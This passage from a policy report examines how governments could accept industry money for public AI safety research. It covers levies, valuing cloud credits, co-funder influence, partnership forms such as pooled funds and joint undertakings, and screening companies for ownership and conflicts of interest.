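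The levy has not ended the argument about influence. In June 2025 UKRI invited bids for the research centre and required bidders to partner with organisations outside universities, listing industry among them. Campaigners protested that this requirement and some of the chosen topics suited gambling companies. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) reported that UKRI revised the call seven times in under two months. UKRI said that it had never required work with gambling companies. Its rules bar operators that pay the levy from receiving the research money and restrict co-funding from them, though a company may supply data for a limited purpose if it neither funds nor co-authors the study.

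Academics also disagreed about who should be eligible. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, told Times Higher Education that researchers who have taken an industry's money should generally wait five years before working on its harms. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that a ban on people funded by GambleAware, a charity that distributed industry donations, would exclude nearly every established gambling researcher. A levy changes who controls new money, but the researchers and methods that the old money supported remain, which is the problem Holman and Bruner raise.

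*The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), a LabourList opinion article, made a similar complaint about prevention grants. It said that officials had turned away independent charities over unspecified problems with eligibility or background checks, while older charities with industry-built reserves got through. Officials have since added seven recipients to the English fund, bringing the number of named recipients to 40 by November 2026, according to Tupikova (2026) in *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*.

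### Levies on AI companies

New York has enacted something close to a levy on AI companies, though it funds a regulator, not research. From January 2027, developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year must share the running costs of a new state oversight office. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state can recover unpaid amounts. The law firm also warns that the federal government may challenge the act, because a presidential order tells agencies to contest state AI laws deemed too burdensome.

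Other proposals would raise much more, mostly for other purposes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on AI companies' revenue, on data centres and on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. One American bill would tax tokens to pay for housing, infrastructure and care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's plan would use technology companies' profits to help with job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026).

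Two proposals come closer to funding research. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls on frontier companies to pay into a common fund for outside testing of their models. *Data Taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes taxing the data that companies use for training and suggests safety research as one use of the proceeds. The tax is mainly meant to slow the development of general AI, so if it worked, it might also shrink the income available for research.

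Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, has proposed a levy on the revenue of every company that sells AI models in Europe. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, the money would go to a fund for European culture, and companies would gain protection from liability for training on material available online. That protection could be worth more to a company than the levy costs. A public funder considering a research levy should check whether the industry is asking for something similar in return.

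An AI research levy would also be harder to design than the gambling one. Britain already licensed every gambling operator and received regular financial reports from them. An AI levy would need rules for which companies it covers and how much of a large technology firm's revenue comes from AI. The British government dropped a plan to treat the four largest gambling operators separately, partly because mergers could soon make the category obsolete. A levy aimed at today's frontier AI developers would have the same weakness.

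The levy's rate matters less than how much of the money reaches research. If AI developers together earned £5 billion a year in Britain, a levy of 0.5% would raise £25 million a year, almost as much as the Alignment Project has received in total. But if only a fifth of that went to research, as with the gambling levy, researchers would get £5 million a year.

The other obstacle is that a levy can take years to introduce. The law has allowed a gambling levy since 2005, and Cassidy co-wrote a study calling for one in 2014, but operators didn't pay one until 2025. A levy may be the best long-term way to pay for research on AI safety, but a public funder that has to open a programme next year can't wait for one.

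### What a contribution in kind is worth

Giving cloud credits, which let researchers use a company's computers without paying, may cost the company far less than giving the same amount in cash. Suppose the credits have a list price of £20 million. A large customer might get the same computing for £12 million after a discount, and supplying it costs the company £6 million. The public funder can defend any of these figures as the value of the gift, so it should decide which one to use before it negotiates.

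The right figure for the programme's budget is £12 million, because the funder would have had to spend that much. Using the list price would overstate the programme's size by £8 million. The £6 million is a better measure of what the company has given up, so the funder should use it when deciding how much public money or influence to offer in return.

The real cost to a company of providing computing credits depends on how busy its data centres are. If the machines would otherwise be idle, the cost may be little more than the electricity. When the machines are full, each hour given to a researcher is an hour the company can't sell, so the cost approaches the market price. The company may also recover some of this cost if researchers become paying customers once the credits run out. Outsiders will rarely see the accounts, but a public funder can ask what discounts similar customers receive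 and get a quote from a rival provider.

Credits are worth nothing to the programme until someone uses them. Amazon's £5 million in credits for the Alignment Project, for example, is the most the project could get from them. If credits last a year and a new research group spends nine months hiring staff, most of them may expire unused. The funder should count credits only when researchers use them and ask for expiry dates that fit the length of the grants.

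Staff time is easier to value. Salary plus overheads gives a fair figure, whereas a consultancy rate includes profit on work the company is supposed to be donating. Data and access to unreleased models often have no market price, so any figure for them would be largely invented. The funder should describe them in words and leave them out of the total. UKRI's rules for gambling research are similar in that an operator that supplies data gains no role in the study.

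### How much work a contribution steers

A company's share of the budget can be a poor guide to its influence, especially when a public funder matches its contribution. For example, a company might contribute £20 million to a £100 million programme, with the public funder supplying the other £80 million. If the funder uses part of that £80 million to match every pound the company puts into projects the company picks, the company can steer £40 million of research, or 40% of the programme, after contributing 20% of the budget.

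If the company provides the £20 million as credits that cost it £6 million, it steers nearly £7 of research for each £1 it spends. The table compares these terms with some alternatives, counting the credits at list price.

| What the company gives, and on what terms | Work it steers | Share of programme | Steered per £1 of its real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20m cash, no say over projects | £0 | 0% | £0 |
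| £20m cash, picks projects for its own money only | £20m | 20% | £1.00 |
| £20m cash, public funder adds £1 for each £1 | £40m | 40% | £2.00 |
| £20m cash, public funder adds £2 for each £1 | £60m | 60% | £3.00 |
| Credits costing it £6m, public funder adds £1 for each £1 of list price | £40m | 40% | £6.67 |
| Credits costing it £6m, public funder adds £1 for each £1 of real cost | £26m | 26% | £4.33 |

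The last two rows show that matching the credits at their real cost leaves £14 million more public money for projects the public funder chooses itself.

Company control grows quickly as more companies contribute. If two companies each give £20 million to a £100 million programme and the public funder matches them one-to-one, the companies together decide how £80 million is spent. The public funder pays for 60% of the programme but chooses only 20% of it. If company contributions reach £50 million, the companies choose everything.

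These figures can overstate a company's influence. Some of the projects it picks would have won public money anyway. If half would have, the company has changed the use of £20 million rather than £40 million. It may also have to choose from a list that independent reviewers have already approved. But the figures leave out the company's influence on applicants who design their proposals to please it, including those it never funds. The arithmetic is most useful for comparing offers before anyone signs, when the funder can still change the terms.

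### Limits on what to accept

A cap on each co-funder should apply to the work it steers as well as to the money it gives. In the £100 million programme, a funder that wants no company to steer more than 10% can accept £10 million from a company that picks projects for its own money, but only £5 million if the funder matches that money one to one, because the company then steers both halves. The funder also needs a cap on all companies together, since ten companies at 10% each would steer the whole programme. Linked companies should count as one, or a parent and its subsidiary could each give the maximum.

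No study gives the right level for these caps. A practical test is whether the programme could continue if its largest co-funder left. In the Alignment Project, a 20% cap would have reduced OpenAI's grant by only about £250,000. OpenAI says the grant has no influence on which proposals the project selects. If so, a cap would do little to prevent OpenAI from steering the research, but it would limit how much the project depends on one company.

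Companies should pay cash commitments up front. If a company promises £20 million in four equal annual payments and a grantee publishes an embarrassing result after the first payment, £15 million is still at risk. Everyone in the programme can work this out, so the company can put pressure on them without making a threat. If a company refuses to pay in advance, the funder can make multi-year grants only from money it has already received. It will make fewer grants at the start, but no researcher will lose a salary because a company changes its mind.

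Credits are harder to secure in advance, so researchers should be able to move their work elsewhere. They can keep copies of their data and code outside the donor's systems and avoid software that runs only on its machines. The funder should pay for a trial move early on, because an untested plan may fail. The drawback of staying portable is that the donor's own tools are often faster or easier to use. Portability also doesn't help researchers who lose access to a closed model, and their best substitute may be a weaker model with open weights.

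The programme also needs a reserve in case the company withdraws, based on the cost of replacing its contribution. If the credits in the earlier example cover three years, replacing them would cost £4 million a year, even though supplying them costs the company only £2 million. A reserve for one year should therefore be £4 million, plus any salaries that depend on the company's cash. Where government accounting rules prevent a ministry from carrying money over to the next year, a written guarantee from the finance ministry can replace the reserve.

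A reserve helped Redwood Research keep paying researchers when its income almost disappeared in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million that year, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. GamCare, a British gambling charity, had £16 million in reserve as it moved from voluntary industry funding to the levy, according to *GamCare Reserves Hit £16m Ahead Of Levy Shift* (2026). But the complaint in LabourList was that reserves built with industry money had helped older charities win public grants. A public funder can avoid that problem by holding the reserve itself and filling it from public money, so that its grantees don't need savings from a company's donations to survive when the company leaves.

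## Choosing the form of the partnership

A company can put £10 million into public research by paying into a common fund, sharing the cost of a call for proposals, joining a public-private research body set up by law, or signing an agreement with one government agency. The form affects who else pays, who decides, who owns the results and how the partnership is most likely to fail.

### Pooled funds

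In a pooled fund, several funders pay for one programme and one body makes the grants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is that body for the £27 million Alignment Project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and recipients could also get cloud credits and advice from AISI's alignment researchers. In the first round, AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects.

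If the funders' money is pooled, no funder can tie its share to a particular project. If £27 million were split into 60 equal grants, each would be £450,000, and OpenAI's £5.6 million would supply about £93,000 of it. If OpenAI withdrew because it disliked one study, the programme would lose the equivalent of 12 grants, but OpenAI couldn't choose which ones.

The Alignment Project doesn't pool its funding quite that fully. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that Renaissance Philanthropy, another of the project's backers, administers OpenAI's grant. Using an intermediary puts some distance between the company and the researchers, but if OpenAI's money paid for extra projects, as the company says, the leaders of those projects may still know that OpenAI made their grants possible. Amazon's credits can't go into a common fund because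 they only buy time on Amazon's machines.

The project also offers recipients venture capital from private funders to speed up commercial alignment products. Investors normally take a share in the companies they fund, so a researcher may start with a grant and no obligation to any backer, then accept an investment that gives a backer part of their company. Private investment may be the quickest way to get a useful safety tool into products, but the public funder should treat it as a separate deal with its own conflicts of interest.

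AISI's announcement of the £27 million gives OpenAI's share but no other backer's, so it doesn't show how much of the money is public. A public funder should publish the size of every contribution. If one company supplied three-quarters of a pool, its departure would end most of the grants, even though the money was mixed.

Pooled funds can also run out of money. AISI reports that it awarded over £27 million in the first round, about as much as the partners had announced in total. That may be why the promised second round looks unlikely this year, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The main backers must decide again before each new round whether to pay, and a company unhappy with the last round's findings can decline.

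A pool can also exist without a public funder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports a fund of more than $10 million for research on the safety and security of advanced models. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists those four companies and several philanthropic donors as the funders. Meridian Prime administers the fund independently.

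An independent administrator can choose fairly among applications, but the fund's mission follows the industry body's mandate. That mandate may be a good one, since the fund supports standard third-party tests of advanced models and its latest call covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents. But if the fund left out a topic that mattered to the public, no minister would have to explain why. In the Alignment Project, by contrast, AISI sets the scope and answers to Parliament through its department.

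Public control hasn't made funding more regular, however. The AI Safety Fund's most recent call closed in January 2025, and the Alignment Project has run only one round so far, so a university group can't rely on either to fund a four-year position.

### Jointly funded grants

A public funder can also run a joint call for proposals with a single company. Suppose a research council and a chip maker each put £10 million into a call for open AI models for materials science. The council handles the applications under its usual rules, and each partner can see what the other has paid. The arrangement ends with the last grant, so the council doesn't have to maintain a coalition or create a new body.

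But the company now supplies half the money, whereas OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's. It must also agree to the topic before a call can open, so it can veto a topic even if it never sees an application. The chip maker would probably prefer a call for large models that need its newest chips to one for methods that run well on old ones. The universities can keep the results if the council's ordinary grant terms apply, though the company may ask for an exception before it signs.

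The public funder can weaken that veto by letting each research team find its own partner. The US Department of Energy has done this on a large scale as leader of the Genesis Mission, which the White House created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* reports that one Genesis call, worth $293 million, required large teams to have a private-sector partner and encouraged small teams to find one. More companies than universities, national laboratories or non-profits took part in the first 278 awards.

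By October 2026 the programme had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). The newest included 12 larger awards totalling $159 million, or about $13 million each. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists a fusion company, several universities and national laboratories among the recipients, with topics from rare-earth extraction to particle accelerator design.

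When teams find their own partners, no single company controls the topic. But a team can't enter the competition for large teams if no company is interested in its idea, however good. This may do little harm in fusion or materials science, because companies want better reactors and materials. It could do a lot of harm in safety research, where a team that wanted to measure how often commercial models deceive their users would first have to find a company willing to partner on the study.

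The number of companies involved doesn't show how much they influence the work, since one partner may help design a project while another only supplies software. Who benefits is also unclear. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, an enthusiastic report on an event that MeriTalk helped to host, says that teams typically keep ownership of their inventions while the government gets rights to use them. The government's rights don't necessarily let a rival company or another university use those inventions. Team members also have to divide ownership among themselves, and a company with experienced lawyers may negotiate better terms than a physics department.

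### Joint undertakings and the gigafactories

Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to create a separate legal body, called a joint undertaking, to run research with public and private members. It can take money from the EU, national governments and companies, and can hire staff on more flexible terms than the European Commission can. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the boards of joint undertakings range from entirely public to mixed ones that include companies. The legal form therefore doesn't determine who is in control, so a public funder has to look at the board's rules.

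The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) buys and runs supercomputers for Europe. It became operational ten months after the Commission proposed it, which is quick for a new public institution, but hiring was slower. Petropoulos and colleagues cite EU auditors who found that EuroHPC recruited only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36.

EuroHPC now has a much larger job. In July 2026 the Commission opened a call for up to seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI models. According to the Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission expects at least €20 billion from private investors. Up to four smaller projects could each receive €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million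 in a second. Up to three larger projects could each receive twice those amounts.

The EU's share is €5 billion, and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* says that participating states will match it, which accounts for the €10 billion. Most of this money is for the second phase. The EU's share of the first phase is only €1 billion, roughly the amount that *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) described as committed. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), a trade article summarising EuroHPC's account, says that most of the public money will come from the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028. Companies would have to decide on large investments before much of the public money was certain.

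In return for its money, the public side gets computing time. EuroHPC and 18 member states will buy it together, and their guaranteed purchases are meant to make the projects less risky for investors. The Centre for Future Generations, in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy*, expected the EU to control computing only in proportion to the public investment, which would be a third if the public pays €10 billion out of €30 billion. The companies could sell the rest to anyone.

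This arrangement has a large advantage for a public funder worried about capture, because the companies are suppliers, and a supplier of computing time has no reason to see its users' research proposals. EuroHPC and the governments can give their third to climate scientists, start-ups or people who test the safety of commercial models, and the data centre's owners gain nothing by objecting. The main risks are the ordinary ones of buying from a contractor, such as high prices and late delivery.

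The deadline for formal bids has already moved twice. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals, but no formal bids had arrived by 22 October 2026, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The Commission then moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the deadline has since moved to 4 February 2027. It also quotes a manager at České Radiokomunikace, a prospective Czech bidder, complaining that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional.

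The lack of bids in October is weak evidence that companies aren't interested, because consortia often submit large bids at the last moment. Nokia, Telia and three other firms announced a joint bid in November (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). But the call allows up to 18 months between signing a contract and starting operations, so if the winners sign in mid-2027 and need all of that time, researchers will have to wait until around the end of 2028 for the first gigafactory.

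Europe would also still depend on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that bidders can get the hardware they need. Public control over a third of the computing time doesn't help if the chip makers can't or won't deliver.

### CFG's proposed laboratory

The laboratory that CFG proposes would have both machines and its own research plan, whereas the gigafactories provide machines but have no such plan. Its budget would be €30–35 billion over three years. About €25 billion of that would go to data centres, leaving €5–10 billion for everything else, including staff and research. The members would be EU countries and their close partners, with the UK, Switzerland and Canada as founding members from outside the European Economic Area.

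In their blueprint, Petropoulos and colleagues would give control to a board with one representative from each member country. Votes could depend partly on how much each country pays, and major decisions would need a large majority. The board would appoint the executive director, admit new members and approve the release of important models, but leave daily operations to the laboratory's managers. Companies could advise but not vote. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that because AI has become so political, a board of apparently neutral experts would only invite covert influence.

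The laboratory would also have two security tiers. Juijn and colleagues would put most research, such as studies of how models work internally, in the lower tier, where work is open and companies can have access as partners. The upper tier would hold models with dangerous capabilities, some defensive technology and the unit that collects reports of AI risks. In-house teams would do most of the work there, with very little outside collaboration.

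The two tiers limit what a company can get for its money, which helps protect the most sensitive findings but complicates contracts. Suppose a company helps pay for a programme in the lower tier, and after two years the researchers discover something that could help attackers. The managers move the work to the upper tier, and the company loses access to research it has paid for. Its lawyers will think of this before it signs, and will probably ask for a refund or a guaranteed right to the results. A refund is safer, since a guaranteed right could give managers a reason to leave dangerous work in the lower tier.

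CFG commissioned The Good Lobby to study possible legal forms. The study compared six existing models, including the original CERN, EuroHPC and the Belgian research centre Imec, and favoured a joint undertaking because that form can take public and private money, sell products and start quickly. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation, and Petropoulos and colleagues think setting up another would take too long for a field that moves as fast as AI.

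### Public control and partial rights

Under CFG's plan, the laboratory is supposed to remain under public control "to avoid the pitfalls of private interest capture". But it could also accept a company's money for programmes that match the company's interests, and give the company part of the intellectual property rights in return. Anyone who copies the plan would have to resolve this tension.

These two policies can conflict even if the board does its job. Suppose a drug company pays €20 million towards a €100 million programme on proteins and receives the exclusive right to use the results in cancer research. The member countries pay the other €80 million and hold every vote on the board, but their hospitals and start-ups can't use the results in cancer research without the company's permission.

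The board might not even discuss such a contract, because it deals with strategy and a deal over part of the rights to one programme could easily count as daily business. The blueprint warns that countries with a lot of influence over programme funding might favour projects that help their own industries. A company that pays for a programme has at least as strong a reason to favour projects that help its own business.

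In CFG's defence, partial rights don't have to be exclusive. If the drug company only gained permission to use the results, and everyone else could get the same permission, the public would lose nothing. Under the blueprint, most of the initial money would also arrive up front from the EU, governments and selected companies, with programme funding as an unpredictable extra. The laboratory could therefore turn down a bad offer in its early years.

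Petropoulos and colleagues say that the first €35 billion can't sustain the laboratory indefinitely and that AI chips last about four years. When the chips need replacing, a manager who is short of money may find it harder to refuse company funding. The board could reduce this risk by approving and publishing every contract that grants rights over results, and by accepting company money only for programmes it has already decided to run.

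The up-front money also creates a conflict of interest. The blueprint lists data-centre providers among the companies that might contribute at the start, and the laboratory would spend most of its budget on data centres. A provider could pay into the budget and then compete for a much larger contract from it. Member countries should not both take a provider's money and buy its services unless a separate body runs the purchase.

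### What critics say the EU has built instead

The Commission has described the gigafactories and a set of research calls, AI for Science, as akin to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, argue that this is playing with words. CERN rests on a treaty between states, has stable long-term funding and brings scientists together in one place, whereas the gigafactories are data centres in different countries.

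Their criticism also applies to parts of CFG's plan. They say CERN takes only public money so that private interests can't affect its decisions, and that it is independent of bodies such as the Commission. A joint undertaking with company funding would not be purely publicly funded, and it might not be independent of the Commission either. CFG would presumably reply that a treaty takes years, while EuroHPC took ten months.

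Hoos and Irgens are right that the gigafactories don't amount to a research institution. They are less convincing on company money. CERN could do without it partly because few companies needed its findings, such as the existence of the Higgs boson. An AI laboratory that refused to deal with companies would lose access to their data and models as well as their money. But it could refuse only their funding and still buy their services and hire their engineers. Hoos and Irgens also have a stake, since CAIRNE's members would be natural partners for a new public research centre.

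### Bilateral agreements and the Genesis pledges

A bilateral agreement, between one public body and one company, is the natural form when the public body wants something only that company has, such as an unreleased model. AISI, for example, tells potential recruits that its staff have priority access to top models.

These agreements are also quick to make, since they involve only two parties. But their terms vary, and outsiders may never see them. One company might let researchers publish freely while another insists on reading drafts first. If the company ends the agreement, the public body can't get the same model from other partners. A sensible public funder will write standard terms and publish any departure from them.

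The Genesis Mission asked companies for contributions one by one, then brought them together in a consortium. In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also made promises, but FedScoop doesn't give the amounts. The consortium grew from 40 member organisations in July to about 70 by November, but it depends heavily on the two chip makers, which account for more than 60% of the promised total.

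FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports total commitments of $2.5 billion from companies and more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies. At face value, these figures mean that companies provide up to a third of the total. Their real share is probably smaller, because they are contributing in kind, with computing time, model access and tokens.

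Public funding for Genesis is less secure than these figures suggest. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A draft Senate bill would allow at most $468 million for the department's Genesis work in fiscal year 2027, and Congress had not yet passed a final budget in late November. The companies have pledged more than five times the amount in the Senate draft, though their pledges may cover several years and other agencies.

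Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that partnerships matter because a lack of funding limits what the mission can achieve. That is true, but the same lack of funding also makes the mission more dependent on companies. If Congress cuts the public budget, the companies' share rises even though they haven't contributed anything more. The programme then has to plan its research around the chips and models that companies have chosen to donate. Gil calls Genesis a decade-long project, and most of the pledged products will be out of date long before it ends.

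### The forms compared

The table sets out the answers for each form. In practice many terms depend on the individual contract, especially those on ownership.

| Form and example | Who pays | Who decides | Who owns the results | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pool (Alignment Project) | Governments, companies, philanthropic funders | A public institute | Grant terms decide; easy to leave with researchers | Backers don't refill it |
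| Industry-led pool (AI Safety Fund) | Companies and philanthropic funders | An independent administrator, within an industry body's mandate | Grant terms decide | No public body answers for its scope or has to reopen it |
| Joint grants (Genesis team awards) | A public funder, with companies as partners | The public funder, but teams may need a company to apply | Usually the teams, with rights for the government | Topics that no company wants drop out |
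| Joint undertaking that buys computing (gigafactories) | Up to a third public, the rest private | EuroHPC and member states for the public share of computing, companies for the rest | No research results; the public side buys time | Too few bids, late public money, foreign chips |
| Joint undertaking that does research (CFG's laboratory) | The EU, member countries and companies | A board of member countries, with companies as advisers | The laboratory, but companies may get partial rights | Programme contracts weaken public control |
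| Bilateral agreement (Genesis pledges) | The company, usually in kind | Each side controls its own contribution | Each contract decides | The company leaves, or the public budget shrinks |

### Which form suits which job

A pool under public control is the best of these forms for safety grants, because mixing the money makes it hard for a company to punish researchers who find fault with its product. The public funder still has to set the scope, publish each contribution and cap its size. Joint grants with one company are acceptable for work that doesn't test that company's products, such as theoretical research or building shared datasets.

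Access to closed models needs a bilateral agreement, which the public funder should sign so that individual researchers don't have to negotiate with each company. The funder should also keep this agreement separate from any donation, because a company that gives money and access under one contract can threaten to withdraw both over a single disagreement.

Shared computing is mostly a service to be bought, and the funder should buy it wherever the budget allows. Suppliers are bound by contract to deliver, whereas a donor can stop giving at any time. A programme the size of the Alignment Project doesn't need a joint undertaking for this, because it can buy time from two or three cloud companies and move work between them. A joint undertaking makes sense when governments want to pay for new data centres together because none of them could get the same price or capacity alone.

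Governments also need to decide who will use the computing they buy. CFG suggests that a European research centre could become the main user of the public share of the gigafactories, and that its teams could start work earlier on smaller public machines and rented ones. That would give the gigafactories some of the research direction they lack and avoid the risk that EuroHPC pays for computing time nobody has prepared a project for.

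Building a public model is much harder than either. It takes one large team, several years of secure funding and control over the finished model's parameters. Sixty grants of £450,000 can't produce such a model. A bilateral agreement could, but the company would bring most of the expertise and have a strong claim to the model. That leaves a joint undertaking with a public board, or a new treaty organisation. The joint undertaking is faster, so it is the better place to start, provided that companies take part as suppliers or paying customers and don't receive rights in exchange for funding.

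A group of medium-sized countries could also do this together, without relying on the EU's institutions. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Martinet, Abecassis and many colleagues, including Hoos, propose that such countries share computing, data and the costly first stage of training, after which each could adapt the model to its own needs. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. They think the partner countries' existing and planned machines would probably be enough to build a competitive model within a few years, but that keeping up afterwards would probably take far more investment.

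Their evidence that talent is available is weaker than it looks. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that includes people who grew up in France or India and now work in California. A public project would have to persuade those researchers to leave.

These plans may all be too small to pay for a model near the frontier. Each year, CFG's laboratory would spend less than 2% of what the four largest American technology companies plan to invest in 2026. CFG's 2025 blueprint cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a developer with fewer resources could compete. But CFG later told the Commission that DeepSeek's efficient models had still required billions of dollars of infrastructure, comparable to that of Western laboratories. The stronger argument for a public model is that it could be more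 reliable or easier to inspect than commercial ones, and it may not need to be the most capable to achieve this.

A government may well use several of these forms at once, often with the same companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both support the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund, and both have promised resources to the Genesis Mission. A researcher who leaves one fund after a dispute with a company may find that the same company supports the next one. A public funder should therefore apply its limit on each co-funder to all its programmes combined, and ask applicants which other funds supported by that company already pay for their work.

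## Screening companies before they become co-funders

Juijn and colleagues want governments to screen companies before taking their money, but they don't describe the steps. In CFG's later blueprint, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that the laboratory could turn away companies with worrying ties to untrusted governments or companies on European sanctions lists. Those grounds would keep out some companies that pose a security risk, but they wouldn't stop a respectable domestic company from paying for research that could embarrass it, which is the main worry in safety research.

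Before accepting a company's money, officials should find out who controls the company, what it would gain or lose from each likely finding, how it has treated outside researchers, and what the programme would come to depend on it for. They can then refuse the offer, accept it, or accept it with conditions. The officials who decide should not be the ones who raised the money, because someone who has spent six months winning a £10 million contribution will hesitate to reject it.

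### Ownership and control

Horizon Europe's rules are a good model for the first step. Article 22(5) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021), which set up the programme, allows limits on who can take part in research that affects the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) describe two kinds of limit. A call for proposals can be open only to organisations established in certain countries. In exceptional cases, it can also exclude organisations established in those countries if their controlling owner is elsewhere. A company with its registered office in Munich could therefore be excluded because of who owns it.

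The second test depends on what counts as control. Tsocheva (2023), in *Ownership control assessment*, explained the definition to applicants for the European Defence Fund, which shares its guidance with Horizon Europe. An owner has control if it could exercise decisive influence over strategic decisions, such as the budget or the choice of senior managers, even if it has never done so. A minority shareholder who can veto the budget may therefore have control. If a strategic decision needs the consent of both an eligible and an ineligible shareholder, the EU treats them as having joint control, and the company fails the test.

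Officials trace a company's ownership through every layer until they reach individual people or public bodies. The decision depends on the nationality of those final owners rather than that of board members. Loans and commercial contracts can also give someone control, so a lender with no shares may count as controlling the company.

Applicants first declare who owns and controls them. The European Commission's *Ownership control declaration* (2023) always requires this of Horizon Europe's associated partners too, although they receive no EU money. This is a useful precedent for co-funding, since a company that pays into a programme may have as much influence as one that receives a grant.

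Officials then check the declaration against documents. According to the European Commission's *OCA messages* (2022), they ask for a chart of the whole ownership chain, the agreements between shareholders, and the minutes of the last three shareholders' meetings, including who attended and how they voted. They also ask for proof of nationality from every ultimate owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes. The organisation has five days to upload everything. The shareholder agreements matter most because they can show that an owner with only 10% of a company has a veto, which a share register does not record.

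Funders can accept foreign-controlled companies on certain conditions. The Smart Networks and Services Joint Undertaking, an EU body that funds research on mobile networks, applied Article 22(5) in its 2025 calls. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a foreign-controlled company could take part if the European or associated country where it was established accepted its guarantees that its participation wouldn't harm the EU's strategic interests or security. Companies that the EU considered high-risk suppliers of network equipment didn't have this option. IRSEM, a French defence research institute, concluded from the Defence Fund's first two years that foreign-controlled companies can take part but need careful checking.

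The rules for AI are stricter towards China. The European Commission lists AI among ten critical technologies in which a funding call can bar Chinese-controlled companies from innovation actions, the projects closest to the market. Organisations established in China itself can't join any innovation action, even as donors of in-kind contributions, unless the Commission grants an exception. Public funders should also apply their exclusions to donors. Otherwise, a company that couldn't join a project as a partner could still supply the project's computers.

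But the EU's test has a large gap: it was designed to protect the EU from foreign governments and doesn't cover commercial conflicts of interest. The same SNS JU calls reserved at least half of the budget on two topics, and 70% on a third topic, for members of an industry association and their affiliates. The association's members include universities, and the joint undertaking exists partly to draw in industry. But a company could pass every ownership check in those calls and still have a financial stake in the results. The United States also reviews companies for foreign ownership, control or influence, and a funder that copied only that kind of review would have the same gap.

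### What each finding would cost the company

To map a company's conflicts of interest, officials can list the main questions the programme will study, with two or three plausible answers to each. They then estimate what each answer would be worth to the company and its subsidiaries, investments and largest customers. Officials can also draw ideas from the World Health Organization's framework for engagement with non-state actors, since companies can gain or lose a lot from health advice.

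How much a company's gain depends on the study's result matters more than the size of the gain. Suppose a chip maker helps pay for a comparison of two ways to train safer models. If both methods need the same number of its chips, it may earn £20 million whichever one wins, so it has no reason to prefer either. If one method needs half as many chips as the other, the company has a conflict of interest, even though it doesn't make AI models and wouldn't appear on a list of frontier developers.

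Officials should also ask who will use each finding. A theoretical result that only specialists read is unlikely to harm a company much in the first year after publication, while a failed safety test could reach a regulator and the company's customers within a week. The funder can ask the company to draw up its own map of conflicts and compare it with the funder's. If the company leaves out an obvious conflict, officials should find out whether it gave the matter too little thought or chose not to mention it.

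### The company's record

A company's past dealings with researchers are probably the best guide to its future ones. The funder should ask the company to list all the outside research it has paid for or supported with model access over the past five years, and to say what happened to each project. Officials should then choose which researchers to call, because the company would choose satisfied ones. Before the calls, the company should release the researchers from any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from answering.

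A company's overall publication rate can hide selective publication. If a company supported 40 projects and 28 led to publications, the rate would look unremarkable, since many projects fail for ordinary reasons. But suppose ten of the 40 tested the company's own products, and only two of those were published. The publication rate would then be 20% for studies that could embarrass the company and 87% (26 of 30) for the rest. The company should have to explain the difference, though the explanation may be innocent.

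Officials should treat safety commitments in much the same way, recording what the company promised, when it promised it, and what it did when keeping the promise became expensive. Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a policy, but one that announces and explains the change is a better prospect than one that edits the policy on its website without telling anyone.

Young companies have little record to check. The funder could first accept a small contribution from such a company for one year, in a part of the programme where it has no strong interest in the results, and use its conduct that year as evidence.

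### What the programme would depend on

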